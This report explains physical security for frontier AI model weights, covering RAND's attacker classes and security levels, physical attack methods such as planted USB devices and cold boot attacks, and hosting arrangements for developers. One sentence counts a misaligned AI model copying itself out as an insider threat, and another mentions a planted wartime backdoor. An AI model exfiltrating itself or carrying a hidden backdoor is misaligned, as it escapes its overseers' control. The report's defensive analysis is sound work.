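# Physical security for frontier AI model weights: what protection frameworks require and what hyperscale data centers provide

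## Model weights, the buildings that hold them and what physical access allows

Physical security for AI model weights means protecting the buildings, rooms and machines that hold trained AI models from people who try to reach the machines in person. It includes fences, guards, locks and visitor rules, as well as less familiar measures such as searching rooms for hidden devices and containing the signals that electronic equipment gives off. The field draws on commercial data-center practice and government rules for classified material, which lead to very different buildings. The kind a developer needs depends on who wants the weights and what an intruder can do once inside.

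### What weights are and where the copies sit

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights. Training sets the weights by running huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its predictions. The weights contain most of what the developer paid for, so the US research organization RAND (2024) concentrated on them in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that supplies much of the field's vocabulary. Recreating the weights requires computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements, whereas someone who copies them needs only machines to run the model on and its architecture (the layout of the network), which a thief might infer from the weights. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. A thief also escapes the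 developer's safeguards and can strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights.

In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models at terabytes and expected it to grow. For example, a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes and takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. RAND considers size an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice or block. Most of that advantage disappears when someone carries the weights out of the building, since a pocket-sized solid-state drive can hold several terabytes. Good network defenses therefore make physical theft relatively more attractive.

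A model's weights are copied many times over its life. During training, they sit in the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, and the training software regularly saves a snapshot (a checkpoint) to storage so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Researchers load the model again to fine-tune and test it. The developer then runs it for its own staff and for paying customers, and sometimes another organization runs a copy on its own premises. Backups add more copies. RAND treats training, research, internal deployment, public deployment and on-premises deployment as five separate environments to protect.

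Serving customers probably creates the most copies of the weights. The two-terabyte model above would fit into 32 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or four ordinary eight-chip servers, with some room left for working data. A site with 220,000 such chips serving only this model could hold nearly 7,000 complete copies, so an intruder would not need to find one particular rack.

RAND also lists copies that nobody monitors: leftover checkpoints, backups that the security team does not know about, and "temporary" copies that a researcher never deleted. As a precedent from outside AI, it cites the theft of a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal data on 17.5 million people. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, and expected developers to move them back into data centers.

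### Who owns the building and who controls its doors

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has observed that large and heavily used models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centers. Many of these belong to hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images and permits to track 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Four arrangements matter here because each puts different people inside the building.

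In a **multi-tenant cloud region**, a hyperscaler runs the buildings, controls all physical access and owns the machines. It sells time on them to many customers, who connect over the network and have no reason to visit. Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus partly fit this description. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that they run both AI and general cloud workloads, and that only about half of Columbus's capacity of a gigawatt or more goes to AI. Google both develops the AI and runs the buildings there. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, but does not say whether it shares buildings with other Azure customers.

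In a **colocation hall**, the landlord and its tenants share control of physical access. The landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and its guards decide who enters the building. Each tenant installs its own machines in a room or cage that it locks itself, and decides who can enter that space. Frontier developers seem to make little use of colocation now. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists about 12,400 older Nvidia chips for SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok) at an Atlanta site under the name of QTS, a data-center landlord. This is probably colocation, though SpaceXAI may have the whole building.

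OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their new capacity from single-tenant campuses that other companies own. OpenAI's Stargate program has seven US sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at the most advanced, in Abilene, Texas, the infrastructure company Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it. At other sites, the developers Vantage, STACK and Related Digital build for Oracle's hardware, while SoftBank is to own the hardware at Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. At least two companies besides OpenAI may therefore need people on site, one for the power and cooling and another for the machines. Epoch AI records builders, owners and users but not guard contracts. Crusoe or Oracle is more likely than OpenAI to staff the gate at Abilene, but this is an inference.

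A data center with a single tenant can still be close to other companies' facilities. Microsoft has partnered with Crusoe on a 900-megawatt site next to the Abilene data center, and the Lordstown data center will be at a plant where SoftBank and Foxconn make AI servers.

Anthropic has the most varied set of hosts:

- Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Epoch AI puts at 1,037 megawatts. It belongs to Project Rainier, the $11 billion development that AWS built for Anthropic and opened in 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.
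- SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1 in Memphis, and Anthropic has used all of their capacity since about June, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).
- Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that Macquarie (2026) announced in August, will develop, operate and lease purpose-built sites to Anthropic. Funds under Macquarie's management own it together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves.
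- Nscale will reportedly supply 460 megawatts at its Monarch Compute Campus for six years, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*.

Colossus 1 is unusual because a competitor owns the machines that run Claude there. "Leased" is also a loose term for the arrangement, because SpaceX's prospectus describes a cloud services agreement at $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Buyers of cloud services do not normally get a say over guards and locks. Anthropic has a better chance to influence security at Theseus, where it can ask for thicker walls or fewer entrances while the site is still being designed, although the landlord will run the finished building. Renting is a long-term arrangement for Anthropic, whose filing for its stock market listing shows $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026),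 in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

Anthropic appears to want more control over the data centers it uses. Its $50 billion program with the British company Fluidstack was the first major build-out it took on directly instead of through a cloud partner, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). In June 2026, Tucson Post's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a report that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases, totaling over a gigawatt, on data centers it plans to operate itself. As the operator, it would control who enters these buildings, though it would not own them.

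The last arrangement is the **campus the developer owns**. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, at 1,246 megawatts. Meta owns Prometheus (676 megawatts) and Microsoft owns Fairwater Atlanta (636 megawatts). An owner can change the guards, ban phones or rebuild a room without asking anyone. But even the companies with the most buildings rent a great deal. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, mentions $279 billion of data-center leases that Meta moved off its balance sheet and $44 billion of rent that Google guarantees on buildings it will never own.

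### Why encrypted disks do not keep an intruder out

Data-center operators commonly encrypt data "at rest", meaning that they store it on the drive in encrypted form and keep the key elsewhere. This protects well against someone who steals a drive, but much less well against someone with physical access to a running server. The server has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, so it holds usable weights in memory, the key to them, or both.

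The key is also tiny, commonly 32 bytes against terabytes for the weights, so an intruder who already has the encrypted weights can steal the key through a very low-bandwidth channel. RAND makes a similar point about side channels, the traces of a computation that escape as power use, sound or radio waves. Many consider it infeasible to leak full weights that way, but researchers have used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

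RAND argues more generally that an intruder can leave behind a device or program that gets around the encryption later, instead of defeating it during the visit. A keylogger (a device or program that records keystrokes) captures a password when an authorized person types it, then stores it or sends it out. Other software copies the data directly while an authorized person is using the system. The equipment is cheap. RAND priced a USB drive that injects keystrokes at $80 and a USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control at $180. In London, attackers who posed as overnight janitors put keyloggers on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Janitors had access to the room, although their work did not involve the bank's payment systems. In a leased campus, the equivalent group includes the landlord's electricians, the hardware owner's technicians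 and all their contractors.

A better-equipped intruder can carry out a cold boot attack by freezing the memory chips with liquid nitrogen, restarting the machine with special software and reading any encryption keys still in memory. Some processors now encrypt their memory to prevent this, but attackers have found ways around some of these protections.

RAND's examples of cheap physical attacks involve ordinary PCs with a keyboard and a person using it. An AI server runs for months without either, so an attacker would more likely need custom hardware and some knowledge of the machine. The precedents are also indirect. In the two leaks of leading models that RAND mentions, from Meta and Mistral, the weights got out through people who had received them legitimately. Burglars have broken into data centers, but they wanted the hardware. In Chicago, a gang incapacitated the guard and stole server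 equipment in the fourth break-in at that facility in two years. The concern about physical attacks is well founded in principle, but the risk is hard to quantify, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are.

### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, seven of them classed as unauthorized physical access, from a USB stick left in a parking lot to a military takeover. Experts scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, labeled by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5). A defense generally first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker could plausibly carry out the attack it is meant to stop.

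| | Attacker class (OC) | Security level (SL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One person with limited professional expertise spends several days and up to $1,000. | The system can likely thwart amateur attempts. |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000, using tools he already has. | The system can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals. |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider abuses existing access. | The system can likely thwart crime syndicates and insiders. |
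| 4 | A hundred specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover. | The system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. |
| 5 | A thousand specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion, with access that a state built up over decades. | One could plausibly claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

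*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions unchanged but renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a new scale for protecting research ideas. The older labels remain in wide use. OC4 and OC5 both cover state-level attackers. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. The budgets in the definitions understate a state's resources because they count only spending on the operation itself and leave out everything the state built beforehand.

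The higher levels are worded more cautiously. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and it offered the levels as benchmarks for security teams rather than a standard for certification. Developers do not publish their own ratings. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working toward SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well below that.

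## Choosing the attacker a site must withstand

RAND's five levels match protection to attackers, but whoever is responsible for the site chooses which attacker it must withstand. That choice depends partly on what each class of attacker can do in person and what it wants. The attacker's aim matters because keeping a spy from copying the weights takes different measures from keeping a data center running through a war.

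### Seven physical attacks and who can carry them out

RAND's feasibility scores run from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single attempt has up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The seven physical methods score as follows:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
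| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Defeating electronic locks and cameras | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Breaking hardware protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by an armed team | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Takeover by soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To get direct access, an intruder can break in, pose as an employee or a client, or tell the guard that he was just inside and forgot something. He can also take a real job with any service that has access to the room, such as cleaning or maintenance. RAND also includes discarded drives that nobody wiped in the direct access category.

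Planting a device is easier and is the only physical method that scores above 1 for amateurs. The attacker leaves a USB stick where an employee will find it and plug it in. In 2008, malware reached the US Department of Defense from a device left in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East, and the incident led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

If the site is well protected, an attacker can instead target the organization's devices in hotel rooms, at airports or in employees' homes. Keeping weights off laptops helps, but a laptop may still hold passwords that help an attacker reach the weights.

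Electronic locks and cameras are computers, so people can hack them. Security researchers have forged master keys for hotel rooms, and activists got into some 150,000 cameras made by Verkada, including their live and archived video. An intruder could use such access to find blind spots or switch the cameras off. The scores for this kind of hacking rise more steeply than those for any other physical attack, from 1 for criminals to 5 for a state's top-priority operations.

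Breaking hardware protections means attacking tamper-resistant chips, such as those that store encryption keys, with drills, acid, lasers or disturbances to their power supply. This is specialist work, and even OC5 scores only a 3. In an armed break-in, a trained team drugs or overpowers the guards, while in a military takeover soldiers seize the building.

When RAND assigned defenses to its levels, it treated an attack as feasible for any attacker class that scored above 1 on it. A site planned for OC2 therefore needs to defend only against planted devices, while one planned for OC3 must also defend against direct access and devices elsewhere. OC4 adds hacked locks, broken hardware protections and armed teams, and OC5 adds takeover. OC3 is probably the lowest sensible choice for a site with frontier weights, because that class includes insiders and every data center has employees and contractors.

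Even a state would probably try to recruit someone who already has a badge rather than send an armed team. RAND gives OC4 a 4 for bribing or extorting an employee and a 2 for an armed break-in. A state could also train its own candidate to apply for a job, which scores 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

### How RAND arrived at the scores

The scores are expert judgments. RAND first asked its experts for estimates, then showed them tentative scores and invited objections, and then held workshops where experts debated the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. The published figures are therefore a rough center of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND also discarded opinions that contradicted recorded cases, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something its members had already done several times.

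Experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, the two right-hand columns of the table, than about the lower classes, and less about physical attacks than about ordinary hacking. Those two columns matter most to anyone planning to defend against a state.

RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 defenses. At that level, the weights sit mainly in ordinary cloud data centers with guards, though copies may exist elsewhere. If an attack targeted a particular defense, such as a tamper-resistant chip, the experts assumed that defense was in place. A campus with stronger protection should do better than the table suggests, so the scores are not forecasts for a real site such as Abilene or New Carlisle.

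Other assumptions make the scores harder to compare with everyday ideas of risk. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if he never gets them. Each score also covers only one attempt. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Real attempts on the same building would not be independent, because a failed break-in puts the guards on alert.

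The scores also combine ability with willingness, which explains why military takeover scores so low. RAND considers a takeover not too difficult for a state, whose soldiers train for much harder targets, but the enormous cost and likely retaliation deter states from trying. These deterrents are much weaker in a war and hardly apply to a government that seizes a data center on its own territory. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state that wants to stay hidden, and warned that protecting weights would be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use force at home.

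### Break-ins on record

RAND's table gives criminals at most a 20% chance of succeeding in an armed break-in, which looks low given the record of the Chicago colocation site robbed in 2007. This is partly because the robbers wanted the hardware, and RAND counts only attacks that help someone steal weights. But the robbers got past the guard and reached the servers, which is most of what a thief of weights would need from a break-in. RAND also notes that a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk to itself. For a lightly guarded colocation site, a planner should probably assume that OC3 can carry out an armed break-in.

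Fences and guards do little against someone the site has invited in. The false janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, described in *The Register* in 2005, needed no weapons because they had an excuse to be in the building at night. The Stuxnet operation against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz also relied on someone with a reason to be inside. The plant's control systems had no internet connection through which to deliver Stuxnet, the malware that damaged its centrifuges. According to a 2019 Yahoo News investigation that RAND cites, a mechanic carried it in on a USB device and plugged it into either the control systems or an engineer's machine. The attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get him inside, and attacked five suppliers beforehand.

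On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country, where they held resisting employees at gunpoint. A private guard force cannot be expected to fight its own country's army, so a developer can best protect its weights from this kind of attacker when it chooses which country to put them in, years before any attack.

Physical methods are also used in routine crime. Of more than 20,000 data breaches that US government bodies have made public, almost 12% involved a physical element, though RAND cautions that the underlying database may define this differently.

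### Theft, sabotage and destruction

RAND's 2024 scores cover only theft. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later paper by the RAND report's first author, Nevo, proposes a national program against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likewise aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets, meaning that nobody should be able to steal them, tamper with them or put them out of use. For a building, it helps to distinguish an attacker who wants the weights from one who wants to spoil a training run and one who wants to destroy the site.

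A thief must get a drive full of weights or a short encryption key out of the building, so exits matter as much as entrances. Useful measures include searching people and equipment on the way out, banning personal devices and sweeping rooms for hidden ones. Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief who defeats every other defense still cannot send the weights out over the network. Keeping fewer copies at fewer sites also helps, because a thief needs only one copy.

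Exit searches and limits on outgoing data do almost nothing against sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't have to take anything out. The saboteur may not need to go near the servers either, since shutting down the cooling stops the training run. The developer can restart from the latest checkpoint, so one short outage does little harm unless it damages the chips. A quiet change to the training data or code could do more harm, since the developer might not notice it until the model was in use. Nevo gives the example of a backdoor that a foreign adversary plants for use in wartime and that would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime.

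Protection against sabotage therefore extends to people and rooms that a plan against theft might ignore. Nobody should work alone on critical equipment, and someone should regularly compare the machines' configuration with a known good copy. The plant rooms need locks and logs. Attackers can also enter the computer network through the control systems in these rooms. They reached the US retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how fully to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between protected areas. They do say that construction must follow different US rules for classified facilities depending on whether the developer wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

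Someone who wants to destroy the site can do it from outside, where guards and locked vestibules are nearly irrelevant. Protection then depends on where the building stands, how much of it a single hit can disable, and whether another site can take over its work. This conflicts with protection against theft, because spare copies of the weights kept far away give thieves more places to steal them. Encrypted backups with the keys stored elsewhere would ease the conflict, though the sites that take over would still have to decrypt the weights to run them. Maintenance also forces a choice between security and availability. RAND's SL5 puts security well ahead, and bars staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. A cloud operator with paying customers has good reason to put availability first.

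### The drone strikes on AWS in March 2026

Until this year, wartime attacks meant to knock out a commercial data center were largely hypothetical. On March 1, 2026, during Iran's retaliation for US and Israeli strikes, "objects" hit an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Around 60 AWS services went down in the region. Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* reported that by the next day AWS had confirmed the objects were drones.

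Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and a strike close to a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to the AWS account quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Some reports counted three data centers as struck. AWS described structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out the fires. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on March 3 that AWS had warned of a prolonged recovery.

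The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). They also affected ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, which describes the strikes as possibly the first on such facilities in a war. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later in March, though AWS did not confirm direct damage that time (Capacity 2026, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*).

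AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers meant to keep a failure in one from taking down the rest. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but on March 1 customers reported outages in two of the UAE zones, and after the later disruption AWS was helping customers move their work to other regions. Spare capacity therefore has to be outside the war zone, which for a large model means enough suitable chips in another country or on another continent.

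None of this appears in RAND's table, because a drone that wrecks a building does not help anyone steal weights. RAND did suggest in 2024 that foreign militaries might attack important models, and cited the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The strikes are a strong reason to plan for destruction at a Gulf site, and a much weaker one in Indiana, which is far from any hostile army. Few of the controls in RAND's levels would help against such an attack in either place, and air defense is mostly a matter for governments.

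### An attacker with a thousand experts

Thiergart and colleagues plan for OC5, the most capable attacker on RAND's scale, which has about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research. A rival state would then have strong reasons to steal the developer's models or stop it from using them. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though their first draft has no measures specifically against this.

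These numbers are large for a burglary but small for a government. The whole budget is less than one month's payment under the cloud agreement for Colossus 1, which is $1.25 billion. RAND cites 2023 testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. A staff of a thousand would be less than 1% of them, though experts years ahead of the field are much scarcer.

Experts disagree about whether any site could resist this attacker. Some of those RAND consulted in 2024 thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce developers' productivity and collaboration. Nevo thinks that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a state's top-priority operations, but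 that the US could build such a facility with government support.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that proven technologies are now enough to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is compatible with Nevo's view, because such a site gives up the "full use" that he has in mind. Fixed software would suit a training campus poorly, because researchers there keep changing the code. Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, wants to cover training as well and is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

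## Physical controls at each of RAND's five security levels

An appendix to RAND's 2024 report lists the defenses for each security level, which a developer chooses according to the attacker it wants to stop. The levels are cumulative, so a site at SL4 also needs everything from SL1 to SL3. Some of the most demanding physical measures are easy to miss because they appear under other headings. For example, the SL4 requirement for a separate room is under weight storage, and a ban on outside contractors is under personnel.

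The table shows how the main controls tighten from SL2 upward. SL1's only physical requirement is a standard cloud provider's data center. The intervals for sweeps and inspections are examples, not fixed rules.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting in | Guards admit only authorized people | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route | No one or two people can get in without further approval | Several armed guards, and nobody works alone |
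| Checks | Visitor log | Hourly sweeps for intruders, monthly sweeps for devices | Paper and electronic log of every entry | Weekly inspection of the machines |
| Phones and laptops | No general ban | No general ban | Banned in and near the protected area | Banned in and near the protected area |
| Separation from other customers | None | Own machines | Own room | Isolated network or sealed devices |
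| Independent layers of defense | No set number | 2 | 4 | 8 |

### SL1 and SL2: an ordinary cloud data center

At SL1, an assessor only has to confirm that the developer keeps its weights mainly with a standard cloud provider whose data centers have guards. A stray copy on a researcher's laptop does not count as a failure.

At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers. Guards must keep out anyone without authorization, and staff must restrict and log visits. RAND says that standard cloud providers' data centers meet the guarding requirement, so an assessor can spend most of the time looking for copies elsewhere. The developer may have copies on its internal network that nobody tracks centrally, and the same rules apply to all of them. A server in an office closet that holds a copy therefore also needs guards and a visitor log. The office itself needs cameras, alarms and guards, as well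 as badge readers that the developer owns and manages.

SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. A cloud technician with a valid badge can pass the guards without an entry in the visitor log. Almost any large cloud site can meet SL2's physical requirements, but the insider gap makes it a poor security goal for frontier weights.

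### SL3: two barriers on every route

At SL3, every path from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints at all times. An assessor can check this by tracing each route on the floor plan, including those through the loading dock and the emergency exits. Repeating the check at night would show whether any route has too few barriers once a staffed checkpoint closes.

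RAND also wants the developer or a high-end professional security service, rather than the building's owner, to handle physical security. This is hard to arrange on leased campuses, where the landlord often supplies the guards. Read literally, it would also exclude a hyperscaler's own guards in its own building. RAND accepts cloud storage at SL3, so it presumably meant ordinary landlords, but it does not say so. An assessor should at least find out who employs the guards and whether the developer can instruct them.

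At SL3, guards should sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour, with a more meticulous search for unauthorized devices about once a month. Someone who plants a device just after a search could have nearly a month to use it. Insiders are among the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, and they may know the schedule, so searches at irregular times would probably work better.

Machines that hold weights or encryption keys must not run less secure applications or other organizations' workloads. A developer that uses a cloud needs a network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, a separate part of AWS for government and other sensitive work. Other customers' machines can still be in the same room.

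SL3 also requires any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material to have security comparable to the developer's own, and RAND explicitly includes the supply chain for air conditioners. The developer runs background checks on all its employees and, every six months, screens those with access to weights or sensitive systems. At a leased campus, an assessor would therefore want to see how the landlord vets its electricians and cooling technicians.

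Testers must also try to get into the building, though RAND doesn't say how often. RAND considers layers independent if each should keep the weights safe even when every other layer fails completely. Testers try each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system counts as having failed. Two doors on the same badge system are not independent by this standard, because one forged badge opens both.

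Researchers sometimes need to work with the weights directly, which makes copying easy. One option at SL3 is a room with no outside network connection, where external ports are disabled and security staff stop people from bringing storage devices in or out. No more than 50 people may have this access. RAND considers the approach promising for the most flexible kinds of research, but costly and hard to scale. It also warns that ensuring nobody is carrying digital technology may become harder.

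### SL4: a separate room and no third parties

SL4 introduces the "protected setup", an area that holds the weights and has only a few defined connections to the outside. It can be a single device or a whole data center. Its size matters because everyone inside has to give up their phone and strict limits apply to every cable that crosses the boundary. A boundary around one server would not work for the two-terabyte model described earlier, because its four servers constantly exchange data.

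Guards and electronic systems together must prevent any one or two people from reaching the setup without further approval. For example, a third person in a separate control room could check who is at the last door before unlocking it, so an attacker who recruited two guards still could not get in.

The hardware needs at least a separate room that nobody can see into through a window and that has no thin walls next to untrusted spaces. These rules address eavesdropping and the simplest attacks covered by TEMPEST, the US government's name for rules and techniques against spying through the signals that equipment leaks. At this level, RAND does not yet require the full protection of a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), the kind of room US agencies build for classified material.

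Technicians also remove components the machines don't need, such as cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Even where untrusted devices aren't allowed in the room, this keeps an intruder from plugging in an $80 keystroke injector. RAND adds confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside the processor while it is in use, and requires that the hardware also resist physical attack.

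For rented buildings, the most consequential rule may be that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected setup. At Abilene, Crusoe and Oracle, which owns the hardware, are both third parties to OpenAI. If OpenAI applied the rule literally, it would need its own technicians to replace a failed chip. A developer could perhaps treat vetted contractors as its own staff, but RAND does not discuss this.

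RAND suspected in 2024 that standard service from cloud providers could not feasibly meet SL4's isolation requirements, though a "more boutique service" might. RAND used the word "suspect" and gave no detailed reasons, so this is weaker than a finding. The single-tenant campuses that developers now rent are closer to the boutique option. They can easily provide a separate room, but the ban on third parties and the limits on outgoing data remain difficult to implement.

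People with direct access to the weights go through a program comparable to the US military's for staff who work with nuclear weapons. Outside testers need a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. In one exercise, a team starts at the server or secure environment that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out.

### How much data may leave at SL4

SL4 also limits how fast data can leave the protected setup over all its connections combined. The limit has to be in the hardware, for example a cable with low bandwidth, so that an attacker who takes over the software still can't exceed it. RAND suggests a maximum of 5% of the size of the weights per year, and says that setting the figure more accurately needs more research. For a model of one terabyte, the calculation is:

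- 5% of 1,000 gigabytes is 50 gigabytes per year.
- A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the limit is about 1.6 kilobytes per second.

Copying the whole model at this rate would take 20 years. However, a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the file to 250 gigabytes. Many models also use a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts of the network process each token. RAND warns that a fraction of such a model, perhaps a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of 250 gigabytes is 62.5 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in 15 months.

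RAND therefore advises assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the size in memory, and preferably less. It gives this advice for a similar limit at SL3, but the same reasoning applies here.

| What the thief needs | Effective size | Time to copy at 1.6 kilobytes per second | Limit at 5% of effective size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full model | 1,000 GB | 20 years | 1,600 bytes per second |
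| A tenth, as RAND advises assuming | 100 GB | 2 years | 160 bytes per second |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 62.5 GB | 15 months | 100 bytes per second |

The number of copies matters too, because RAND's wording applies the limit to each protected setup. Suppose a developer has 20 setups with the same model, and an attacker finds a weakness that they share. If each setup leaks a different 5% of the model over a year, the attacker ends up with all of it. A developer with many setups would need a lower limit for each one.

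This is hard to combine with serving the public. A token is about four characters of English text, so 1.6 kilobytes per second is roughly 400 tokens per second. That may be enough for a research group that reads its results on a screen outside the boundary, but far too little for a campus that runs thousands of copies of a model for customers. Drawing a separate boundary around each copy would raise the total output but also multiply what an attacker could take.

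RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and barely noticeable to legitimate users, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both sides could be right about different sites. A training campus has little reason to send out much data until the model is finished, and the developer can then move the weights in a separately approved transfer. At SL3, RAND already requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy.

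Limiting output over cables does not stop someone from carrying out a drive in their pocket. RAND bans such devices from the protected setup but leaves enforcement to the developer. Its 2026 report on protecting research ideas, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is more specific and includes exit screening at level 4, such as bag and clothing checks or walk-through detectors.

### SL5: nobody works alone

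At SL5, several armed guards and electronic systems secure the protected areas at all times. Nobody, however senior, may interact with the system unless another trusted and authorized person is present. Staff must physically remove or disable microphones, antennas and similar parts, because disabling them in software is no longer enough.

Someone must also inspect every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs, replaced cables and unauthorized additions. This is realistic for a small room but much harder at a large campus. A site with 220,000 chips has about 27,500 eight-chip servers. Weekly ten-minute inspections of each server would require about 115 full-time inspectors, or 230 if they worked in pairs. A developer would probably have to keep the isolated network small, automate part of the inspection or seal the racks so that tampering is visible.

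RAND offers two ways to store the weights. The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects developers to use for training and at least some research. Information should rarely leave this network, and several people must review anything that does, including paper documents. RAND suggests carrying information out on optical discs, and each disc or other storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, or 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model.

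No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network per month by all routes combined. This limit is surprisingly high, since it allows 600 gigabytes a year, 12 times what SL4 allows for a one-terabyte model. At that rate, a thief who needs only 62.5 gigabytes would have them in under six weeks. The SL4 limit on network connections still applies because the levels are cumulative, and reviewers should notice large transfers on discs. Even so, a developer with a one-terabyte model should set a much lower cap.

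More people also have to enter the building because the network is isolated. RAND allows outside connections only for uses critical to production, so researchers who need the weights for anything else have to come in person, pass the guards, and have a second person in the room with them.

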